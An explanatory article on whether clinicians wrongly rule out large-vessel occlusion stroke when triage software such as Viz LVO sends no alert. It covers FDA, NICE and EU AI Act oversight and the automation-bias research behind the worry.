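# When stroke-detection software raises no alert: do clinicians rule out a large-vessel occlusion too early?

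## Large-vessel stroke and the software that looks for it

An ischaemic stroke begins when a blockage, usually a clot, cuts off blood to part of the brain. A blockage in one of the large arteries supplying the brain is called a large-vessel occlusion (LVO). These strokes are a minority, but they cause a disproportionate share of death and disability. Many can be treated by thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter up to the clot and pulls it out. The sooner this is done, the more it helps. Since 2018, American hospitals have been able to buy software that checks scans for LVOs and alerts the stroke team by phone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to get suspected cases reviewed sooner, not to show that an artery is open.

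Suppose a woman of 70 arrives in an emergency department two hours after her right arm went limp and her speech failed. A technologist takes a plain CT scan of her head and then a CT angiogram (CTA), a second scan in which injected contrast makes the arteries visible. The software receives a copy of the images. Ten minutes later it has sent no alert, and the radiologist has not yet reported. The lack of an alert makes a blockage slightly less likely. The worry is that doctors read much more into it and stop looking for a blockage that is there.

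### The arteries and the clock

The two internal carotid arteries run up either side of the neck and supply most of the brain. Each divides inside the skull, and the larger branch is the middle cerebral artery. Its trunk is the M1 segment, and the branches off the trunk are M2. The basilar artery, a single vessel at the back, feeds the brainstem. *Prevalence of large vessel occlusions in an unselected hospital-based stroke cohort* (Roland, Markaki and colleagues, 2025) looked for occlusions among 3,152 ischaemic strokes at a Stockholm hospital. M1 accounted for 39% of the occlusions, the internal carotid for 19%, M2 for 16% and the basilar for 4%.

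Whether to remove a clot by thrombectomy depends largely on where it is. In the current American guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) recommend thrombectomy for a blocked internal carotid or M1 within six hours of the first symptoms, and up to 24 hours in patients who meet stricter imaging criteria. They also recommend it within 24 hours for a blocked basilar artery with severe symptoms. For M2 clots, they consider removal reasonable but of uncertain benefit in the dominant branch, and advise against it in the lesser branches.

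The same guideline cites a pooled analysis of five trials that measured the effect of delay. When the operator could reach the artery three hours after onset, the odds of a better outcome were 2.8 times as high with thrombectomy as without it. The ratio was 2.0 at six hours and 1.6 at eight hours, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from no benefit. Among the 390 patients in whom thrombectomy restored substantial blood flow, each extra hour lowered the share who went on to live independently by about five percentage points. Later trials found that some patients still do well when treated after many hours, but those trials used imaging to select people whose brain tissue was dying slowly, and nobody knows in advance whether the woman in the emergency department is one of them.

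### From the scanner to the stroke team

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how four Houston hospitals set up Viz.ai's software. Every patient with a suspected stroke had a plain CT and, straight after it, a CTA. The images went to a cloud server, and transmission and analysis together took less than five minutes on average. Everyone on the clinical team had to install an app, which alerted them if the software detected an occlusion and let them view the images and message one another. Doctors assessed patients in person during the day and by telemedicine at night.

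The software runs alongside the older route, in which a radiologist opens the scan, finds the occlusion, telephones the neurologist or thrombectomy specialist, and finishes the written report afterwards. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) defines triage software as a tool that works in parallel with this route and removes no scan from the reading queue. The FDA's decision summary on Viz.ai's product, reproduced by Innolitics (2018), gives timings for both routes in 44 patients whose occlusions the software detected. On average, the radiologist called 59 minutes after the CTA, while the software sent its alert after 7 minutes. The averages are rough because most radiology reports in the test set didn't record the time of the call, but the gap is large.

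Several people can therefore act before a radiologist's report exists. The emergency doctor can start a clot-dissolving drug based on the examination and the plain CT. A specialist who gets an alert can preview the images on a phone and begin to gather a team, but the FDA stressed when it announced the product that the specialist must still review the images on a clinical workstation. In a hospital that does not perform thrombectomy, someone has to decide whether to transfer the patient, and *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT for rapid identification* describes that decision as depending on confirming the occlusion.

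When the software raises no alert, the app prompts none of these people. The thrombectomy specialist may not know that the patient exists. The radiologist is the next to report on the CTA, unless the emergency doctor or a neurologist examines it carefully first.

### How the first detector works

Viz.ai's product, launched as ContaCT and later renamed Viz LVO, was the first of its class. The FDA summary covers version 1.0.

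The software first rejects scans that are incomplete or of poor quality, that show no contrast in the brain, or that are distorted by metal such as an aneurysm clip. It then removes the skull from the image, aligns what remains, and traces the large vessels. Contrast travels with the blood, so an artery blocked by a clot looks shorter than it is. The software measures the length of the contrast-filled stretch and sends a notification only if that length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm.

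A higher threshold would catch more occlusions but also send more false alarms. An artery that measures 61 mm, just above the current threshold, triggers no alert, the same as one far above it. According to the summary on Innolitics, the algorithm gives the user no other diagnostic information, so the doctor cannot tell whether the measurement was close to the threshold.

Some misses make sense in the light of this method. Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, checked a later version in a large American hospital network and listed the commonest reasons for a missed clot. It sat in a side branch, or the software had traced the vessels wrongly. In other cases the blocked stretch was short, lay at the far end of a branch, or hid behind another vessel. An artery with a clot near its far end can still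 fill for most of its length. (They describe that version as a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition program, so the 60 mm rule may no longer be the whole story.)

### Why a phone stays quiet

The woman's doctor has received no alert. Any of these could be the reason:

- The software analysed the scan, and the arteries it covers are open.
- The software analysed the scan and missed an occlusion that was there, which is a false negative.
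- The occlusion is in an artery that the product does not cover. Viz LVO looks only at the M1 segment and the end of the internal carotid, a limit that the company wrote into the product's official indications in 2022, in a filing that Innolitics (2022) reproduces.
- There is no result. The scan never reached the server, the filter rejected it, or the analysis is still running. In one of the 44 timed cases the alert came almost 13 minutes after the radiologist's call.
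- The software sent an alert and nobody saw it. Users of Viz LVO can switch its notifications off, and phones run out of battery.

Only the first of these is reassuring, and only about some arteries. The maker of Viz LVO does not claim that it detects M2 or basilar occlusions, which together made up a fifth of the occlusions in the Stockholm series. Checking the app's list of suspected LVOs does not distinguish a patient whose arteries the software found open from one whose scan never arrived, because neither appears on it.

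Some products offer more than an alert. Canon's Automation Platform, the subject of *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, highlights possible abnormalities and gives the radiologist an overview of the imaging findings. When software has a results page, a negative result can appear there as a line reading "no LVO detected" or as a blank where a finding would go. An explicit line is useful because it distinguishes a scan that the software analysed from one that never reached it. But it also looks like a finding, so a doctor who wouldn't record the absence of an alert might well copy "no LVO detected" into a patient's notes.

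### What a silent scan is worth

The counts for a worked example come from Karamchandani and colleagues, who compared the software's output with neuroradiologists' readings of CTAs from 3,851 patients with suspected stroke. They counted occlusions of the internal carotid and M1.

| | Occlusion | No occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 172 | 109 |
| No alert | 48 | 3,522 |

Sensitivity, the share of true occlusions that the software flags, was 78% (172 of 220). Specificity, the share of occlusion-free scans that it leaves unflagged, was 97% (3,522 of 3,631). Both describe the software's performance on patients whose condition is already known. A doctor who has received no alert needs the false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that do contain an occlusion, which was 1.3% (48 of 3,570).

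The software missed more than one in five occlusions, yet only about one in 74 scans without an alert had one. The second figure sounds far more reassuring, mostly because these occlusions were rare. Only 5.7% of the patients had one, so a program that never raised an alert would have had a false omission rate of 5.7%. The rate also depends on which occlusions are counted. When Karamchandani and colleagues included M2 occlusions, the number of scans with an occlusion but no alert rose from 48 to 141, and the false omission rate rose to about 4%.

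For a single patient, the sum starts from the chance of an occlusion before the software ran. Call that chance *p*. Then

false omission rate = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

If a patient's symptoms give her a 30% chance of an occlusion, then at the table's 78% sensitivity and 97% specificity, that chance falls to about 9% when the software raises no alert. If the initial chance is 50%, it falls to about 18%. These estimates assume that the software performs equally well in patients with mild and severe symptoms, which may not be true. The woman's limp arm and lost speech put her risk well above that of the average patient in that network, so the 1.3% figure doesn't apply to her. The software's overall record is the least reliable guide for the patients most likely to have a missed clot.

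### No LVO and no stroke

A doctor can draw two wrong conclusions when the software raises no alert. The first is that a patient with an LVO doesn't have one, so she gets her thrombectomy late or not at all. The second is that she has not had a stroke. This would be a mistake even if the software never missed an occlusion, because most strokes do not involve a large vessel. Roland and colleagues found an LVO in 11.3% of their ischaemic strokes, which is probably an undercount because only half of the patients had a CTA in the acute phase. The review they cite puts the share at 30% of confirmed cases. On that estimate, a flawless LVO detector would raise no alert for seven in ten people with an ischaemic stroke.

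Those people still need treatment. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that doctors can often diagnose an ischaemic stroke from the symptoms together with a plain CT that is normal or shows only early changes. For eligible patients with disabling symptoms, they recommend clot-dissolving drugs within four and a half hours, without requiring advanced imaging first. The woman in the example is two hours in. Once the plain CT has excluded bleeding, she should have the drug if nothing else rules it out, whatever the software's result. A doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean "no stroke" withholds the drug even though the decision to give it doesn't depend on the CTA.

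A negative software result is diagnostic if the maker has tested it, and the regulator has authorised it, as grounds for excluding the condition. An advisory negative may affect only how soon somebody reviews the scan. The absence of an alert from LVO triage software is an advisory negative. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, the FDA said that these products cannot rule out an LVO and that an unflagged scan may still contain one. Karamchandani and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their own counts. When there is no alert, they advise clinicians to stay vigilant and review the CTA carefully, particularly if the patient's symptoms point to a blocked artery.

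## What regulators assumed about a missed case

When the FDA authorised the first LVO detector in 2018, its reviewers concluded that a missed occlusion would leave the patient no worse off than if the hospital did not have the software. That is true only if clinicians respond to a scan with no alert as they would without the software, and the maker had submitted no evidence on whether they do. In 2022 the FDA warned that an unflagged scan may still contain an LVO.

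### The ContaCT decision

Viz.ai applied in September 2017 to market its product, then called ContaCT. Nothing like it was on sale, so the application went through the De Novo route, in which the FDA decides what controls a new kind of device needs. The agency granted the application on 13 February 2018 and gave its reasons in *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT*, the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces.

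The company had tested the software on 300 CTAs from two American sites, about half of them with an LVO. Neuroradiologists read every scan to establish the correct answer, and an extra reader settled disagreements. Sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). The software therefore missed about 18 of roughly 150 occlusions. The study excluded the kinds of scan that the software's filter rejects, so these figures are weak evidence about patients for whom it would have produced no result.

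The software's alert came an average of 51 minutes before the radiologist's call, but that average covers only the 44 patients whose occlusions the software had found and whose reports recorded the time of the call. The FDA's reviewers acknowledged that this selection might bias the average, but thought the gap was too large for that to matter. They did not discuss the sample's exclusion of every occlusion the software missed. Nobody reported how long the patients with those occlusions, about 18 in all, waited for a call.

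Timings for the missed cases would not have shown much anyway, because the test was retrospective. The radiologists' times came from old reports, and the company ran the software on the same scans later. The test could measure the software's speed and accuracy, but not whether a doctor who expected an alert and didn't get one would look less carefully.

A reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same scans with and without the software, could have tested that. Viz.ai did not conduct one because, according to the summary, the device has no diagnostic output other than the notification. On that view, the software can influence a diagnosis only by sending a notification, and clinicians would not react to the absence of one.

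### Why a missed clot was supposed to add no risk

The reviewers went through the four possible outcomes. A correct alert brings the specialist in sooner. A false alert costs the specialist a little time. If there is no occlusion and no alert, care goes on as usual. Their argument about a missed occlusion runs like this:

1. The software sends no notification.
2. Radiologists read every scan in the usual way, whatever the software has found.
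3. The ordinary route therefore identifies the occlusion, just as it would have done without the software.
4. So there is "no risk compared to standard of care for the patient".

Steps 1 and 2 describe the product and the hospital's procedures. Step 3 follows from them only if everyone involved does the same things at the same speed when the software raises no alert as they would without the software. The reviewers never state this premise. It requires the radiologist to open the scan just as soon and search it just as thoroughly, and the emergency doctor to be just as ready to phone and press for a reading.

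The premise was more plausible than it may sound if the product was used as labelled. ContaCT notified only a neurovascular specialist, and its labelling limited the app to these specialists and users with similar training. A radiologist who never learns what the software found cannot be swayed by it. But in the four Houston hospitals that Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues studied, everyone on the clinical team had to install the app.

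Giving up the premise would not by itself have sunk the application. Suppose a correct alert saves 51 minutes, and false reassurance delays the recognition of a missed clot by *d* minutes on average. Patients with an occlusion still gain time on average as long as

*d* < 51 × sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity).

The limit is about six hours at the 87.8% sensitivity in the FDA's summary, and about three hours at the 78% that Karamchandani and colleagues later measured. This calculation is crude, because it uses the time until a phone call rather than the time until treatment, and because a patient whose clot goes unnoticed for several hours may lose the chance of thrombectomy. Still, the reviewers could have accepted some risk to the patients whose clots the software missed and judged it worth taking for the others, but they wrote that there was no risk.

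The regulators' own list of risks fits badly with the assumption that a missed case adds no risk. They named five risks and called them all minor. One was that failure to prioritise a scan with positive findings could lead to "incorrect and/or delayed patient management". Perhaps "delayed" meant later than for a patient whose scan the software flagged, which would be consistent with no added risk, but "incorrect" is harder to explain that way. Another risk was that alerts about some patients could push other patients' scans down the queue. The regulators also foresaw that clinicians might misuse the output for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis.

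Against all five they set the same two kinds of safeguard, design testing and labelling. The label told users not to rely on ContaCT "to make or confirm diagnosis". It did not mention excluding one, which is the mistake that a missing alert invites. (A lawyer might argue that "make" covers a diagnosis of no occlusion. A tired doctor at three in the morning might not.)

### The rule for the whole class

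The ContaCT decision also created a device category. The FDA wrote the terms of that decision into a regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Later makers could use a shorter route, called 510(k) or premarket notification, by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Software in this class leaves every scan in the reading queue and is not allowed to mark or highlight any part of the image. A clinician who gets an alert therefore still has to find the blockage. The standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". FindLaw's copy of the regulation, current to January 2025, has the same wording.

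The ban on removing scans from the queue matters most for a missed occlusion, because it means that a radiologist will eventually read the CTA, but it sets no deadline. Unless the department has time to spare, prioritising some scans delays the others, and a two-hour delay in finding an LVO can still seriously harm the patient. The queue also does not control what an emergency doctor concludes before the radiologist reports.

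The regulation also requires the maker to show effective triage (the FDA's example is a shorter time to review of prioritised images) and to test the algorithm's standalone accuracy. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail. A company could meet all these requirements without ever observing a clinician read a scan that its software had failed to flag.

### The letter of 2022

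By April 2022 the FDA had reason to think that clinicians were not using the software as the agency had assumed. In a letter to health care providers, it wrote that "information from real-world use" suggested that providers might not know what LVO triage software was for. It warned that using the software for other purposes could lead to misdiagnosis and to injury or death.

The agency told clinicians that the software cannot rule out an LVO and advised them to find out which arteries their product covers. It repeated that an imaging physician still interprets every unflagged scan, but added the condition "when used as intended". In 2018 the reviewers had assumed that this ordinary reading would happen, but four years later the agency thought it necessary to remind people to do it.

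The FDA did not describe any cases or say how many reports it had received, which hospitals or products they involved, or whether any patient had been harmed. "Real-world use" could mean that doctors had stopped looking for clots when no alert came, that they were treating an alert as a confirmed diagnosis, or that they expected the software to find M2 occlusions. The advice about unflagged scans makes the first reading likely. The letter is evidence that the FDA was worried, but very weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

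In response, the agency said it was working with manufacturers to make sure clinicians understood the products, and it asked hospitals to report adverse events. It announced no change to the software or to the evidence manufacturers must supply. In July 2023 it added a newly published study of the products' accuracy in practice but did not change its recommendations.

### A petition to skip premarket review

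In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells AI for reading X-rays and CT scans, petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered triage software and programs that detect or diagnose abnormalities, according to the notice the FDA (2025) published that December. A maker of triage software that already had one clearance in a class could have skipped review of its new products in that class. It would have had to monitor its products after sale, provide training and meet the class's existing requirements.

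Before exempting a device, the FDA considers, among other factors, whether users would readily detect a change that affects its safety before the change caused harm, or whether the change would not materially increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis. A false alert is easy to notice because somebody opens the scan and finds the artery open, but an LVO detector that began to miss more clots would just send fewer alerts. The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition partly for this reason, warning that failures of radiology AI "may be silent" and appear as missed findings or delayed diagnoses (RSNA, 2026).

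The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, set conditions for the exemption rather than rejecting it outright. It strongly supported the petitioner's proposal to supply exempted software only to sites that train their staff on the specific device and whose main clinical users can interpret the images without it. The College complained that official descriptions of intended users are sometimes too vague to distinguish these physicians from other staff who see the output, and said this can lead to misinformed use that changes the device's risks. The concern applies to stroke software because an app on every team member's phone reaches many people who could not read a CTA unaided.

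The College then drew a more doubtful conclusion. It suggested that if all the main users are qualified to read the images themselves, the FDA might no longer need studies showing that software improves readers' performance, and could rely on the software's accuracy alone. (Those requirements apply to detection and diagnosis software, and never applied to triage software.) This repeats the 2018 assumption, though only for experts, that a reader's performance doesn't get worse when the software is wrong.

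The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page reply, which Carey describes most fully in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency's main objection was that one clearance does not show that a company can develop the next product competently. It had looked at all the products cleared over several years under one code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, always at least partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from companies with an earlier clearance. It also objected that the petition would let manufacturers judge their own risks and choose their own monitoring, and would give the FDA no way to assess their plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited the risk of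 false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

The petitioner had claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a program's performance changed, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA disagreed, saying that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader and the software are right until the output has already led to a misdiagnosis. The agency had been much more confident in the ContaCT summary, where it reasoned that ordinary reading made a false negative harmless. It no longer treated the radiologist as a complete safeguard. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since the question in 2026 was whether users would notice a faulty product, and a user can miss a fault without being misled by it.

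Harrison.ai still makes this argument. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the refusal, the company backed a proposal to use tests of the software alone, instead of studies with many readers, as the main evidence of safety. It argued that clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". Perhaps they do when the software raises an alert, but when it raises none, they have no recommendation to verify.

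### Britain leaves the question open

In Britain some of the same products have a broader role. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, assessed stroke software as an aid to reviewing and reporting scans. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) describes two of the products, e-Stroke and RapidAI, as detecting and locating LVOs. The American triage class does not include locating them. If a program normally shows where the clot is, a doctor could easily take a blank result to mean that there is no clot.

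NICE allowed the NHS to use three products, e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz, while researchers gather more evidence, and restricted ten others to research. It could hardly have kept the software out, because 99 of England's 107 stroke units already had some. NICE requires a healthcare professional to review the scan and hospitals to keep their existing reporting protocols. The committee also wanted clinicians to be cautious about changing their findings because of a software result. NICE last reviewed the guidance in May 2024, when it added Viz to the permitted list, and has since renumbered it as HealthTech guidance 708. The current version of NICE's *Recommendations* keeps these conditions.

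The committee was much less certain about missed occlusions than the FDA's reviewers had been. NICE's external reviewers first found 15 accuracy studies, all of which tested the software by itself. One also reported how accurately clinicians read the scans, but not whether they and the software had missed the same patients. This overlap matters because a false negative may do little harm if a radiologist reliably catches the clots that the software misses. But if both struggle with the same small or distant clots, the lack of an alert will seem to confirm the radiologist's mistake.

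Studies of treatment times had a similar gap because they included only people with a positive scan result. Most suggested that patients got treatment sooner after a hospital installed the software, but the committee concluded that it could not tell whether a false negative delays treatment. Clinical experts told it that patients could do worse if the software influenced a decision and led to a missed diagnosis. The experts expected clinicians to find most missed occlusions eventually, for example because symptoms persisted, but perhaps too late for thrombectomy.

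The committee also considered scans that the software fails to process. In the one published study that gave reasons, the software failed to process 20 of 176 CT perfusion scans, which show blood flow in the brain. The committee's patient expert feared that such failures could delay diagnosis. NICE has asked for data on how often the software fails, and on how well clinicians identify patients for treatment with and without it. The FDA did not ask for that comparison before it authorised ContaCT.

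### The European Union's duty of awareness

The European Union names the psychological problem most directly. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which can include AI in medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that helps its overseers remember that people may trust its output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

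Makers of medical software do not yet have to comply with the Act's high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law postponed those duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. ICT&Health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* counts radiology tools and diagnostic software among the products with a postponed deadline. The duties may be reduced before then, because the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where the rules for a particular industry contain equivalent ones. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the amendment passed, describes a separate proposal, which negotiators had not yet settled, to remove medical devices from the high-risk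 framework entirely.

Even when it is in force, the duty might do little for a patient with a missed clot. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the burden on providers without adequately addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that authorities will find it hard to enforce a requirement of awareness. It is also unclear what counts as relying on an "output" when the software has sent nothing. A manufacturer could explain automation bias in its training material and still have the app show the same empty space for a patient whose arteries are open and for one whose scan never arrived.

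## Why the absence of an alert could change a clinician's judgement

In 2018, the FDA's reviewers assumed that a doctor who receives no alert behaves like a doctor who has no software. Psychologists who study alarms had by then spent almost two decades explaining why the two might behave differently. Most of their experiments tested students on simulated cockpit gauges, so they can show how a missing alert might mislead a stroke team, but not how often it does.

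### Compliance and reliance

An alarm affects people both when it sounds and when it doesn't. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer suggested treating these as separate kinds of trust, an idea he developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means relaxing when there is none. For example, a pilot complies with a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice by acting when it comes on, and relies on it by not checking for ice while it stays off.

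Given this distinction, we would expect false alarms to lower compliance, because people learn to ignore the alarm, and misses to lower reliance, because people learn to keep checking for themselves.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student steered a moving ball with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

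Students with the alarm that often missed failures still trusted it when it sounded, and responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm. They overlooked only 5% of the failures that the alarm missed, but they steered worse, which the researchers attributed to their watching the gauge. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a genuine alarm as those with the perfect one. They also steered worse while the alarm was quiet, even though it never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge.

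So people can cope well with an alarm that misses things. These students, however, knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed red or green after every trial to show whether they had been right. A stroke team gets no such feedback. If someone finds the clot the next day, perhaps nobody will connect it with the missing alert. Dixon and colleagues note that an operator can spot a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) write in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that it is still unclear whether the two errors have different effects because of this difference in visibility or because of trust in the system as a whole.

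In the hospital network that Karamchandani and colleagues studied, the software produced more than twice as many false alerts as missed occlusions of the internal carotid or M1, and the false alerts were easier for clinicians to notice. If clinicians behave like the students, those false alerts may have protected some patients by making doctors warier of the software in general. Cutting false alerts without catching more clots would then improve the software's specificity but might also make its misses more dangerous. Nobody has tested that prediction in stroke care.

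### Errors of omission

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier divided the mistakes people make with automated aids into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't detect it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite other evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that separated omission errors from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

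The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Both groups had all the information they needed on the screen, so the difference came from having the aid.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly against 83.68 for those without it, because it helped with the many events it announced properly. A hospital using stroke-detection software could likewise see better results overall but worse results for the patients whose clots the software missed.

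Students followed the aid's wrong instructions in an average of 3.92 of six other events, more often than they missed an unannounced event. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found a similar difference when an aid failed for the first time after performing correctly. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. A doctor who gets no alert and doesn't look for a clot makes an omission error. A doctor who reads "no LVO detected" and accepts it over the patient's symptoms is closer to making a commission error, so the explicit message may mislead more strongly than the absence of an alert.

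Researchers often attribute omission errors to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to workload rather than to a fault of character. It appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Emergency doctors work under similar conditions. A doctor with six other patients has good reason to spend less time on whatever the software seems to be handling.

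In a second experiment, Skitka told some students about omission errors and how to avoid them, and gave others ordinary training. Telling them this had no significant effect on how many unannounced events they missed. One experiment with students can't settle whether warnings help, but it gives little support to the FDA's reliance on labelling or to the European Union's duty of awareness.

### Rare targets

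The software could also affect the radiologist who does open the scan, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to search for a target on a screen. A later paper, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

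*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much readier to answer "absent", but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. According to one leading account, rarity shifts two thresholds, so people need more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. A clinician reading a CTA might therefore dismiss a doubtful narrowing or not follow every branch to its end. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a less technical explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

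The effect also appears in clinical practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. They knew that the later session was an experiment, which could also have affected the results, but they are unlikely to have tried harder there than with what they took to be real patients.

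LVO software sorts scans into a group where occlusions are common and a group where they are rare. In Karamchandani and colleagues' counts, 61% of the scans with an alert had an occlusion of the internal carotid or M1, against 1.3% of those without one. A radiologist who knows that a scan triggered no alert is therefore looking for something rarer than it would be in unsorted scans. In laboratory experiments, a cue that a target is unlikely can produce the same kind of misses as targets that are actually rare.

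The effect may be smaller in stroke, for several reasons. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grows with the difference in prevalence, which is only about four percentage points between all scans and those without an alert. The shift was also larger in experiments that told searchers after each trial whether they were right, and radiologists seldom get feedback that quickly. Small studies reported the most extreme results, so the pooled average may be too high. Finally, a radiologist who reads that the patient cannot speak or move her right arm has a strong reason to expect an occlusion, even without an alert.

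### When everyone assumes that someone else has looked

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust a first impression too little as evidence comes in. Early closure, which doctors usually call premature closure, means settling on a diagnosis before checking it properly. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* describes a version of early closure in radiology, in which a reader who is satisfied that an image is normal stops examining it too soon.

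The emergency doctor treating the 70-year-old woman with the limp arm and lost speech notices that no alert has come and begins to think of a seizure or a migraine, both of which can imitate a stroke. The doctor assumes that a radiologist will look at the arteries anyway. The radiologist sees an unflagged scan and a request that now reads "?seizure", and assumes that the stroke team would have phoned about a likely LVO. The thrombectomy specialist, at home, assumes that somebody would have called. Each of them is being fairly reasonable, but nobody responsible for determining whether she has an LVO has been told that the question is still open, and the changed request gives the radiologist another reason not to expect a clot.

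More readers provide more safety only if their errors are independent. Two readers who each miss one clot in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated. If both search less carefully because there was no alert, they will tend to miss the same clots, including some that either would have found with a careful look.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person helps. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, although one also had arithmetic to do. Pairs missed unannounced events about as often as individuals did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group also found no benefit from having two people search together for rare targets. Of the seven remedies the group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection,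 and those also produced more false alarms. Neither experiment resembles a hospital, where a radiologist has skills that the emergency doctor lacks, but both are evidence against the idea that adding a second person is enough.

### Gains for some patients, losses for others

Software that makes doctors less careful when there is no alert could still help more patients than it harms. Whether it does depends on five quantities:

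- *p* is the share of scanned patients who have an LVO.
- *Se* is the software's sensitivity.
- *u* is the chance that clinicians without the software detect an LVO in time to treat it.
- *a* is that chance when the software has sent an alert.
- *q* is that chance when it has not.

Without the software, the probability that a scanned patient has an LVO and gets a timely diagnosis is *pu*. With it, a share *Se* of the occlusions trigger an alert and the remaining 1 − *Se* do not, so the probability is *p*[*Se* × *a* + (1 − *Se*) × *q*]. Subtracting *pu* gives the net effect per scanned patient:

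net effect = *p*[*Se*(*a* − *u*) − (1 − *Se*)(*u* − *q*)].

The first term is the gain among patients whose occlusions the software finds, and the second is the loss among those whose occlusions it misses. If *q* equals *u*, as the FDA's reviewers in effect assumed, the second term is zero and the software can only help.

This example uses invented figures. One patient in ten has an LVO (*p* = 0.10). Clinicians detect 90% of LVOs in time without the software (*u* = 0.90), 97% when the software raises an alert (*a* = 0.97) and 70% when it raises no alert (*q* = 0.70). The table compares two detectors, one with the 87.8% sensitivity in the FDA's ContaCT summary and one that misses about two occlusions in five.

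| Per 1,000 patients scanned | Sensitivity 87.8% | Sensitivity 59.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusions with an alert | 87.8 | 59.4 |
| Timely detections gained among them | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Occlusions without an alert | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| Timely detections lost among them | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Net change | 3.7 more | 4.0 fewer |

The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. The clinicians behave identically in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the software's sensitivity. With these figures, the software does more good than harm only if its sensitivity exceeds (*u* − *q*) ÷ (*a* − *q*), which is 74%. The prevalence *p* affects the size of the result, but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

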